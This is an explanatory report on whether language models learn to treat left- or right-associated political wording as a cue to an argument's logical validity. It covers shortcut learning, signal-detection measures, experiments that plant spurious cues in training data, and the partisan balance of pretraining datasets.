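# Whether language models learn to judge an argument's validity by its political vocabulary

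## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. People increasingly use them to judge arguments. On the social network X, users regularly ask the chatbot Grok to settle political disputes, as Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) note in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever political vocabulary it uses. But if arguments in one political side's vocabulary were more often correct in a model's training data, the model might learn to treat that vocabulary as a sign of good reasoning.

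Take four short arguments about an unnamed town.

| | Left-associated wording | Right-associated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All undocumented migrants in the town are tenants. All tenants in the town pay the water charge. Therefore, all undocumented migrants in the town pay the water charge. | All illegal immigrants in the town are tenants. All tenants in the town pay the water charge. Therefore, all illegal immigrants in the town pay the water charge. |
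| Invalid | All undocumented migrants in the town are tenants. All people in the town who pay the water charge are tenants. Therefore, all undocumented migrants in the town pay the water charge. | All illegal immigrants in the town are tenants. All people in the town who pay the water charge are tenants. Therefore, all illegal immigrants in the town pay the water charge. |

The invalid versions reverse the second premise. Some tenants may have water included in their rent, and the migrants may be among them, so both premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

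A sound judge labels both arguments in the top row valid and both in the bottom row invalid, without needing an opinion on immigration or any facts about the town. A judge that went entirely by wording and favored the left would label both arguments in the left column valid and both in the right column invalid. It would get half the arguments right on each side, so comparing its scores on left and right would show no difference.

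### Validity, plausibility and political words

An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound. The form of an argument is what remains when letters replace the words for particular things. In the top row it is "All A are B; all B are C; therefore, all A are C", and in the bottom row it is "All A are B; all C are B; therefore, all A are C". The political term takes the place of A, and replacing it throughout with another term does not change the form.

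This holds even though the two terms differ slightly in meaning. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the same pair in *Framing the Narrative* and point out that contested labels can carry presuppositions. This complicates questions about policy, because changing the label may slightly change the question. It hardly matters for the four arguments, because A can be anything. It would matter in an argument that depends on the label's meaning. For example, "This person is an illegal immigrant; therefore, this person has broken a law" looks compelling to many readers, but much less so with "undocumented migrant" in the premise. A test of validity has to exclude such arguments or add the missing premise.

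Some everyday arguments are not meant to be valid in this strict sense. *Assessing Reliability and Political Bias In LLMs' Judgements* (Gubelmann and Karray, 2025) distinguishes formal inferences, whose form guarantees the conclusion, from material inferences, whose premises only make it reasonable. Content legitimately affects whether a material inference is good, and a further fact can undo the inference. A difference in how a model treats two material inferences may therefore be justified, so formal inferences are a cleaner test. From here on, "valid" means formally valid.

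Plausibility is how believable a statement is, given what is known of the world. An argument's validity does not depend on the plausibility of its conclusion. The toaster argument is valid even though its conclusion is absurd. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but the premises do not establish it.

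A political marker is a word, phrase or name that readers associate with one political side. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2016) makes this idea precise by defining the partisanship of speech in the US Congress as how easily an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Suppose, with invented figures, that one party uses a phrase nine times in every 100,000 and the other uses it once. An observer who hears the phrase, having had no idea of the speaker's party, should put the chance of the first party at 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The paper also separates differences in wording from differences in topic. Choosing between "estate tax" and "death tax" is a difference in wording, because both name the same tax, while talking more about taxes in general is a difference in topic. Only differences in wording matter for the four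 arguments, because their topic stays the same.

A model's stance is the side it takes on a political question, which is distinct from its verdict on an argument. Someone who opposes a policy can admit that an argument for it is valid but dispute a premise. Debate studies often measure something between stance and verdict. Elbouanani and colleagues, for example, record whether a model challenges, qualifies, accepts or amplifies a user's argument, separately from its stance. Accepting an argument in that sense depends on its premises and relevance as well as its logic, so a model could rightly accept one valid argument and challenge another.

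### How a word could come to count as evidence

A cue is a surface feature of a text that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes that answer right. Its reliability is the share of cases in which following it gives the right answer. Imagine a training set of 1,000 labeled arguments, 500 worded in the vocabulary of the political left and 500 in that of the right. If 400 of the left-worded arguments are valid and only 100 of the right-worded ones are, the rule "left-worded means valid, right-worded means invalid" gets 800 of the 1,000 right, so the cue's reliability is 80%. If 250 on each side are valid, the same rule gets 500 right, which is no better than chance.

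In that second dataset, the markers could still reveal every writer's politics. How well a word identifies a political side is separate from how well it predicts a correct answer, so texts full of partisan language may contain no cue to validity.

A shortcut is a decision rule built on a cue. It works on the training data but fails where the cue no longer holds. Gubelmann and Karray call much the same thing a "shallow heuristic", and their example is a rule that inferences favoring one political party are likely to be valid.

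Language models are trained in stages, and a model could learn to treat political vocabulary as a cue to validity at any of them. In pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples to give it a broad base of information (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model might pick up the cue there if people who favor one vocabulary also happened to argue more carefully in the texts collected. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, and a cue learned at this stage likely comes from how the dataset was chosen. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat the way a dataset came about as a common cause of both the task it teaches and any slant its examples share. If the task and the slant appear together in every example, the model cannot use the data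 to tell them apart.

Training on preferences rewards a model for answers that people like and penalizes it for answers they dislike. Developers often use a reward model for this, a second model trained to score answers as human raters would. If raters scored arguments higher when they liked the wording, the reward model could learn to do the same. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought, which gives them a chance to work through an argument's form.

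### Three explanations

If a model answers "valid" more often for left-worded arguments, the simplest account is the word explanation: the marker itself has become a cue. "Undocumented", for example, would have appeared alongside correct answers in training, so the word now moves the verdict toward "valid". The water-charge arguments should then show the effect as well as any others, even though nobody has a political stake in the town's water charge. Replacing the marker with a neutral term should remove the effect.

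The belief explanation is that a model more readily accepts arguments whose conclusions it finds believable. This is a kind of content effect, a change in verdicts on validity that comes from what an argument is about. A model with left-leaning beliefs would find more left-leaning conclusions believable and so accept more of the arguments for them as valid, even if political markers had no link to correct answers. Vocabulary would matter only if it changed what the conclusion claimed or how likely the model thought it was. The two columns of the table should therefore be nearly alike, because the conclusion gives a model little to believe or disbelieve, unlike the claim that immigration raises wages.

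Then there is the writer explanation, which starts from the fact that training text comes from many kinds of people. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models infer from a text's features what group of writers it belongs to and continue it in keeping with that group. Their concern is truth and falsehood, but the idea carries over to verdicts on arguments. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues write the chance of an answer as a sum over the personas, or kinds of writer, that a model entertains:

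P(answer | text) = Σ P(answer | text, persona) × P(persona | text)

Suppose a model mixes two personas, one that calls the invalid water-charge argument valid 40% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. If the first persona has a weight of 0.3 under right-associated wording and 0.8 under left-associated wording, the chance of a wrong "valid" is 26% with the right-associated wording and 36% with the left-associated wording. The difference comes entirely from the weights, because each persona's error rate stays the same.

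In one version, the model reasons as it thinks the writer would. In another, it assumes the text comes from someone who is usually right and accepts the argument for that reason. In both versions, the political word is one of several signs of who the writer is, so a formal style or the name of a newspaper should be able to have the same effect.

The three explanations can all be true at once. The word and writer explanations are especially hard to distinguish because both predict that changing a single term will change the verdict.

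### A shift in verdicts and a loss of ability

An argument's political side can make a judge more likely to call it valid, whatever its logic, or worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The table below gives invented results for a model that judged 100 arguments of each kind.

| Wording | Valid arguments called "valid" | Invalid arguments called "valid" | All arguments called "valid" | Accuracy |
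|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60% | 80% |
| Right | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40% | 80% |

The model is equally accurate with left and right wording. It makes 10 mistakes on valid arguments and 30 on invalid ones with left wording, and 30 and 10 respectively with right wording. The verdict shift is the difference in how often the model labels arguments "valid" in two sets with the same proportion of valid arguments. Here it is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. Comparing only average accuracy would hide this effect, which appears only when valid and invalid arguments are scored separately.

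Suppose a model judges 100 valid and 100 invalid arguments in each political wording. It labels 80 valid and 20 invalid arguments "valid" with left wording, and 65 valid and 35 invalid ones "valid" with right wording. Its verdict shift is zero because it labels half the arguments "valid" in both cases. But its accuracy is 80% with left wording and 65% with right wording, which is a loss of ability on right-worded arguments.

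Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and reasoning, puts numbers on the distinction. Trippas and colleagues use it to describe a judge who senses how strong each argument is and says "valid" whenever the strength passes a threshold, called the criterion. With H for the share of valid arguments called "valid" and F for the share of invalid arguments called "valid", ability (d′) and criterion (c) in the simplest version of the theory are

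d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the table, d′ is 1.81 for both wordings. The criterion is −0.38 for left wording and +0.38 for right wording, which means that a left-worded argument needs less apparent strength to pass.

The accuracies in the table are equal because the two criteria are equally far from zero. A judge with the same d′ and a criterion of zero would score 82%. If the criterion were lowered until half of all invalid arguments passed, accuracy would fall to 73% with no change in ability. So an accuracy gap between left and right does not prove a loss of ability, nor does equal accuracy prove fairness. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same theory to a model's decisions about when to act. They add that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on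 the benchmark's mix of examples. The safest comparison is therefore between matched pairs of items in one test that have the same logic and differ only in their political side or wording.

Other measures in this field use similar arithmetic. For each side, Gubelmann and Karray count the invalid arguments wrongly accepted and subtract the valid ones wrongly rejected. They then subtract the left's figure from the right's and divide by the number of arguments per side. For the table, that gives (10 − 30) − (30 − 10) = −40, and −40/200 is −20%. This is the same size as the verdict shift, and the minus sign means that the shift favors the left. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, calculate the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible conclusions, once for valid arguments and once for invalid ones, and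 average the two results. With left and right in place of plausible and implausible, their formula also gives 0.20.

### Which links researchers have tested

For a language model to learn this habit, a pattern in its training data would have to affect what it learns, and what it learns would have to affect how it judges an argument. Researchers have tested parts of this process directly and other parts only by analogy.

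*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the political stance of training documents with the stance of models. This is direct evidence about stance, but it doesn't show whether arguments that use one side's vocabulary are more often correct. The explanation that models learn to judge validity by political vocabulary depends on whether they are.

On the learning step, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) trains models on synthetic text to see whether they associate a sentence pattern with a subject area. This tests cue learning directly, but the cue is not political. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use political material, financial advice from Reddit that skews right, and then check the model's political lean on unrelated topics. Elbouanani and colleagues fine-tune models on matched articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, a machine-written rival,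 and then measure whose arguments the models accept in debate. This is closer to the report's question, but accepting an argument in a debate differs from judging it valid.

The last link has the most direct test. Gubelmann and Karray swap the parties and politicians in valid and invalid arguments and ask models to judge them. The swap also changes whom the conclusion favors, so the belief explanation could account for a difference in verdicts as easily as the word explanation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues change the contested terms and keep the substantive question the same, but they measure stance, and they say their design does not isolate causes. None of these experiments adds a political marker to training data as a cue to validity and then scores the model's verdicts on valid and invalid arguments separately.

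## How a model learns to use a word as a sign of the right answer

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right continuation. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

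A model with a single weight is enough to see what this does to a cue. Take the imaginary set of 1,000 arguments in which 80% of the left-worded ones and 20% of the right-worded ones are valid. Let c be +1 for left wording and −1 for right wording, let y be 1 for a valid argument and 0 for an invalid one, and let the model's probability of "valid" be

p = 1/(1 + e^(−wc))

The weight w starts at zero, so p starts at one half for every argument. Each example changes w by an amount proportional to (y − p)c. At the start, (y − p)c is +½ for the 800 arguments whose wording agrees with the right verdict and −½ for the other 200. The average is +0.3, so w rises. It settles at ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, where the model gives left-worded arguments an 80% chance of being valid. By then the average penalty has fallen from 0.69 to 0.50. If the cue's reliability were 50%, the changes would cancel and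 w would stay at zero.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the cue means, so a spelling habit, the length of the text or a tag that marks a reliable source could gain weight in the same way. How much weight a cue gains depends on how much the model can already work out without it. If the model gives every argument the right verdict with near certainty, y − p is close to zero and the weight barely changes.

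*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of programs that choose the best algorithm for a problem, defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but only during training. Under a strict reading of this definition, a political marker could never be spurious in a test of validity, because an argument's form fully determines whether it is valid. The marker becomes useful only because a model detects the form imperfectly.

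### The case of "not"

The classic example of a word cue in a test of argument comprehension involves BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined BERT's results on a task that gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, or unstated assumptions. The model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

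Choosing well seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies, which the task does not supply. Yet BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao suspected word cues and defined three measures for them. For a word k in a dataset of n items:

- applicability, α = the number of items in which k appears in exactly one of the two warrants
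- productivity, π = the share of those items in which the warrant containing k is the right one
- coverage, ξ = α/n

A cue's productivity is how often the warrant containing it is correct, counting only items where the cue appears in just one of the two warrants. The strongest single cue was the word "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64% across the whole dataset. Always picking the warrant with "not" would apply to 640 of every 1,000 items and get about 390 of them right. Guessing on the remaining 360 would add about 180 correct answers, for an overall accuracy of about 57%.

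That is far short of 77%, and on the test items alone the productivity of "not" was just 52%, so BERT must have drawn on many cues at once. Other common words such as "is" and "do" were also informative, as were pairs such as "will not". BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, and Niven and Kao took this as a sign that it had learned when to ignore the word in favor of subtler patterns. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, with no claim or reason and so no argument to judge, its best run still reached 71%.

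They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated, which made the wrong warrant the right one. Each word now appeared equally often in right and wrong warrants. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% accuracy on this balanced version and reached 53% at best.

Picking a warrant depends on knowledge of the world, so it does not test validity. Natural language inference comes closer. In this task, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small classifier scored 89.4% on a standard dataset for this task. The same classifier scored 61.6% when it was trained on the second sentence alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

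### How much weight a cue deserves

A judge that can partly follow an argument has to combine its own understanding with the cue. Suppose that half of all arguments are valid and that the judge sees both a cue of reliability r and a noisy signal x of the argument's validity. The signal is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean +d/2 for valid arguments and −d/2 for invalid ones, so d measures the judge's ability and is the same as d′ in signal detection theory.

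By Bayes' rule, the signal contributes dx to the log odds that the argument is valid. The cue adds or subtracts

λ = ln(r/(1 − r))

depending on which verdict it favors. This is also the value at which the single weight settled above. The best rule on the training data is to answer "valid" whenever the total is positive. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the judge's accuracy is

Φ(d/2 + λ/d) when the cue agrees with the logic

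Φ(d/2 − λ/d) when it conflicts with the logic

| Ability d | Cue reliability r | Accuracy ignoring the cue | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 84.1% | 92.3% | 71.8% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 90% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 46.1% | 52.1 |
| 4 | 90% | 97.7% | 99.5% | 92.7% | 6.8 |

In the first row, using the cue raises the judge's accuracy on the training data from 84.1% to 86.1%. On arguments where the cue is right only half the time, the same judge's accuracy is 82.0%, about two points lower than if it ignored the cue.

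These small changes make a large shift in verdicts easy to miss. If the cue is political wording and left-worded arguments were more often valid in training, then in a balanced test the judge will call about 60% of left-worded arguments valid and about 40% of right-worded ones.

The table also implies that the cue should affect better reasoners less. Doubling d shrinks the gap from about 20 points to about 2, because the logical signal is then usually strong enough to outweigh the cue, which still adds the same λ. A weak judge with a very reliable cue does worst when the cue and the logic conflict, and in the third row it does worse than chance.

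By the same reasoning, a given model should rely more on the cue when an argument is hard, because d is lower for hard arguments. A strong model might show no shift on three-line syllogisms but a clear shift on long proofs. The value of r for real political markers depends on the training data, so the toy model can't determine it.

### Easy features and hard ones

The toy judge gives the cue exactly the weight that the training data justify, but neural networks often give an easy cue more weight than that. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros that contained two features. A single layer could extract the easier feature, while the harder one required combining several inputs nonlinearly. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easier one matched it less often, yet in some cases the networks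 suppressed the harder feature in favor of the easier one.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) later compared networks with the best possible classifier in a set-up much like the toy model, with two normally distributed features. The experiments varied how reliable each feature was and how available, meaning how easily a network could extract it. Linear models stayed close to the best weighting of the two features. Adding one nonlinear layer was enough to make a network rely too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks relied on it even more.

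A political marker is much more available to a model than an argument's form. The marker is one or two words in a fixed place, while reading the form of the water-charge arguments requires tracking which term comes first in each of three sentences. If language models behave like the networks in these experiments, they could give a marker more weight than λ.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also seem to prefer easy features. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on features that depended on whether a hidden subset of bits contained an odd number of ones. Features with more bits in the subset were harder to learn. When the transformers had five easy features that were right 60% of the time and one that was always right, they generally failed to use the perfect feature once its subset was large enough. They did better with only two features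 to choose from, and with 80,000 or more training examples they used the better one, so enough data can overcome the preference.

Pretraining on human writing also makes some features easy for a language model to use before fine-tuning begins. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that two things predict a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model: how extractable it was after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for using it. Political wording is probably very extractable, because pretraining data contains so much partisan text.

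### Planting cues in the training of language models

Experimenters can also plant a cue in the training data of a full-sized language model. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, using three of Meta's Llama models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. They built nine datasets, each with its own artificial pattern, and made two versions of each, with the pattern affecting 10% or 90% of the examples. They trained each model on every version with three different methods, which produced 162 trained models. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good answers. The other two also use bad answers and train the model to prefer the good ones.

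Some of the patterns were irrelevant words. In one dataset of questions about a document, the right answers contained a date and the wrong ones did not. In a dataset of math problems, the right solutions contained "the", "number" or "in". The change from 10% to 90% barely affected accuracy. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 42.3% for the dates and from 55.1% to 56.7% for the math words.

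Other patterns greatly reduced accuracy. When the right answer to document questions was nearly always "no answer", accuracy after supervised fine-tuning fell from 46.5% to 10.8%. But that dataset narrowed the task itself rather than adding a cue to it.

The flat results for words and dates are weak evidence that the models ignored them. Shuieh and colleagues compared average accuracy, which in the toy model falls by only two points while verdicts shift by twenty. They did not separately score cases where the cue agreed with the right answer and cases where it conflicted. Their percentages also describe how many examples showed the pattern, which is closer to Niven and Kao's coverage than to reliability. In addition, the cue was in the answers the models learned to write, whereas a political marker would be in the argument they have to judge. Learning to put dates in answers is a change of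 style that need not make them less correct.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* tested what happens when a cue conflicts with the content. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 short statements that linked pairs of names, such as a city and its country. Each type of relation had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For countries, one version read "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The patterns were deliberately neutral, so the words didn't reveal that the sentence was about geography. The models were then tested on completing pairs, either in a pattern from the pair's own subject area or in one from another area.

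| Size of OLMo-2 model, in billions of weights | Trained wording, own area | Trained wording, other area | Antonyms, own area | Antonyms, other area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 42% | 90% | 41% |
| 7 | 92% | 51% | 90% | 49% |
| 13 | 94% | 40% | 93% | 56% |

Accuracy was 90% to 94% within a subject area and 40% to 56% across areas, whether the sentences kept their original wording or had key words replaced with synonyms or antonyms. The models kept answering as before as long as the sentence pattern stayed the same, even though antonyms change what a sentence means. The largest model lost as much accuracy as the smallest when the trained wording was used in another area.

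These models were recalling facts, and each pattern matched its subject area perfectly throughout training. A political marker would probably be a much less reliable cue. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning can make a large pretrained model depend on a feature of wording that is irrelevant to the answer.

The same researchers looked for the effect in models they hadn't trained, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its accuracy on one sentiment task dropped from 69% to 36% when synonyms of an instruction came from another area. But the researchers counted an instruction as belonging to the model's own area if the model had answered correctly with it, and that selection alone would likely produce some drop.

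### Whether better reasoning protects a model

If a written chain of thought raises d, it should reduce reliance on cues. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it did in the models of that time. In one test, the researchers added a true but irrelevant clause containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence of inference problems. GPT-4's accuracy dropped by 31 points when it answered directly and by 23 when it reasoned first. For Google's Gemini-Pro, the drops were 23 and 8 points.

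Yuan and colleagues also found that larger models were more prone to shortcuts when they answered without reasoning. This seems to contradict the prediction, though part of the difference between model sizes may be a floor effect. The smallest Llama model scored only 42% on the ordinary three-way problems, so its score couldn't fall far before reaching chance.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models rely less on misleading cues. *Think Twice* (2023) found that, with some exceptions, models with more pretraining and more weights relied less on misleading features in question answering. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), increasing a model from 100 million to 1 billion weights did not reduce how much planted correlations harmed its recall of facts. Size is at best a rough stand-in for d. A stronger learner may also combine weak cues into a more reliable one, as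 BERT did, so that r rises along with d.

Reasoning models go through another stage of training, in which the model writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. The reward is the same whether the right answer came from logic or from a cue. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Of Chains and Gains*, using models that look at an image, reason about it and score its quality. When text that didn't describe quality was correlated with the human scores in training, the models learned to score by the text. Models trained on the same text without the correlation were unaffected.

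Li and colleagues also tested whether the scores depended on the written reasoning by replacing a model's reasoning about one image with its reasoning about another. Before reward training, the swap reduced the correlation between a smaller model's scores and people's from 0.60 to 0.05. After training with one common type of reward, the swap reduced it only from 0.89 to 0.81. The model had become more accurate and less dependent on its written reasoning. A larger model remained much more dependent on its reasoning. Judging a picture may also require written steps less than judging a proof does.

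Shortcuts can also damage a model's reasoning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used rewards to train a model on stories about what characters believe, where a shortcut led to the answers. The training lowered the logical consistency of the model's reasoning from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10, as rated by another language model. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) found a milder effect in small models trained on arithmetic, which skipped the intermediate step more often when a number in the problem revealed the likely answer.

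In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the result that fits the prediction least well. They trained a language model to answer factual questions with a web search tool and math problems with a programming tool. In some runs, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a label from a web index. After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school math problems with the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. But when the math problems carried code-like tags in training, the model used the programming tool hardly more often on tagged factual questions than on untagged ones.

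The difference matched what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed flat. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a shortcut only once it can use the tool reliably, so greater competence could make it more vulnerable.

This doesn't refute the toy model, in which a more capable judge is less likely to learn a cue because it makes fewer mistakes for the cue to correct. Rewards can strengthen the link between a tag and searching only once searching earns rewards. The model most at risk may therefore be one that judges arguments well enough to earn rewards but still makes mistakes that a cue could help it avoid. The tag's existing associations also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. A political word with no prior link to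 sound reasoning might likewise be slow to acquire one.

Recent frontier models may still use surface patterns on tests of formal reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studied CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A simple classifier that used only surface features of the questions scored 87%. When Clarke and colleagues removed all the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, frontier models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On a similar test from another source, the models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing.

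Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data, but they can't confirm this without seeing that data. A model could also beat chance by guessing from what it knows about the subject of a question. The simple classifier scored 79.1% on the other test, much better than the frontier models. The two tests evidently share some surface patterns that the frontier models did not use.

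### Balancing the data

The obvious remedy is to write every training argument in both political vocabularies and give both versions the same label, as in the table of water-charge arguments. Left-worded arguments are then valid exactly as often as right-worded ones, so the wording doesn't help predict validity. If the model's weight on the wording starts at zero, the average update to it is also zero.

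Balanced fine-tuning should also reduce a weight that a model learned in pretraining. If w starts at 1.39, the average push in the one-weight model is −0.3. In a model that can also follow the logic, that push weakens as the model's verdicts become more certain. Training on easy arguments could therefore leave some of the cue's weight in place, which could later affect verdicts on harder arguments.

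Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, tried balancing on a task close to judging validity. They trained small transformers to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. In the original data, the number of times the statement appeared in a problem correlated with the right answer at 0.43. They made a near-copy of each problem by adding or removing a few facts or rules, which changed the answer but kept such counts almost the same. This lowered the correlation to 0.08 in the combined data.

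Balancing raised accuracy on problems from a different generator by 7 to 9 points when the models also trained on step-by-step derivations. Without the derivations, its effect ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 8 points. Balancing seems to work best alongside training that teaches the logic, because removing a cue doesn't teach it.

Even when single words are balanced, combinations of words can still predict the right answer. Suppose left-worded arguments in a dataset are always valid when they concern immigration and always invalid when they concern taxes, with the reverse for right-worded ones. Arguments in each vocabulary are valid half the time, as are arguments on each topic, but vocabulary and topic together predict every verdict. Niven and Kao found this problem when they also trained BERT on balanced data. It scored above chance again, because some combinations of words in the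 claim and the warrant still went with the right answer. A dataset would need to balance political wording within each topic, and ideally within each argument form.

Another approach is to reward the decision that the cue affects. Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each web search was necessary, and they penalized the unnecessary ones. The tag then had no effect on searching in the math problems where it had previously added 39 points. The equivalent for arguments would be to reward correct steps as well as a correct verdict, though a judge that had learned the political cue could pass it on.

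Better scores on new data are not enough to show that any of this has worked, because a model can improve on a new test by using a cue that also happens to predict the right answer there. In *Think Twice*, models trained directly on other question-answering datasets still relied on misleading features more than people did.

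## Is political vocabulary tied to correctness in training data?

The cues in those experiments were easy to measure because the researchers had planted them or could count them in a small dataset. Political wording in a language model's full training data is harder to measure. No published study seems to have counted how often the arguments written in each side's vocabulary are correct in such data. Existing research measures how much text each side contributes and how accurate each side's factual claims are.

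A difference in how much text uses each side's political vocabulary is easy to mistake for a cue to correctness. The two imaginary training sets below each contain 1,300 passages, of which 910 are correct.

| Training set | Left-worded passages | Correct | Right-worded passages | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| B | 650 | 520 (80%) | 650 | 390 (60%) |

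In set A, left-worded passages outnumber right-worded ones by more than three to one, but the wording doesn't predict correctness, because about 77% of both the correct and the incorrect passages are left-worded. Set B has equal numbers of left-worded and right-worded passages, but a model would have reason to trust the left-worded ones more.

Volume can still have side effects. Suppose the one-weight model from the previous section gets a second weight, for how often passages are correct overall, and then trains on set A. Its estimate for left-worded passages rises from 50% toward 70% faster than its estimate for right-worded ones, because set A has more left-worded examples, but the gap disappears as training continues. A lasting effect on the model's ability to follow arguments seems more likely. A model trained on three times as much left-worded text may follow left-worded arguments better,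 which would make it less accurate on right-worded arguments without necessarily making it call fewer of them valid.

### How much text each side contributes

The most detailed figures on volume come from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which covers six datasets behind three families of open models. The researchers chose families whose pretraining data do not overlap. They randomly sampled five of the datasets and used all of the sixth, leaving out the code and math sections. They then used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

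| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning of OLMo 3 on example answers | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
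| Dolci DPO | Training of OLMo 3 on preferences | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the two used after pretraining. Those two also contain the least political text.

The classifier's errors could push the ratios either way. On 2,923 human-labeled news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount the left. It also labeled 14% of the neutral articles as political. It must make this mistake far less often on ordinary web pages, since it gave only 2% to 6% of documents in the six datasets a political label. But with so many neutral documents, even a small error rate could account for a sizable share of those labeled political. The second test set, drawn from web documents, had no neutral examples, so it could not measure this error.

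They also checked the skew against the news outlets the documents came from. Among documents from 94 heavily visited US outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the dataset. This check was not fully independent of the classifier, because it used only documents the classifier had already labeled left or right. In addition, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning.

The study then compares the stance of the documents with the stance of the models. For each of eight policy issues, a dataset's stance is

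(S − O)/(S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a position and O the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, minority protections and the like, and 641 opposed it, for a stance of 0.52. To measure the models' stances, the researchers asked them about 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, in many different wordings. Across the eight issues, the correlation between data and model averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset. It ranged from 0.96 for OLMo 3 after fine-tuning to a statistically insignificant 0.66 for Pythia.

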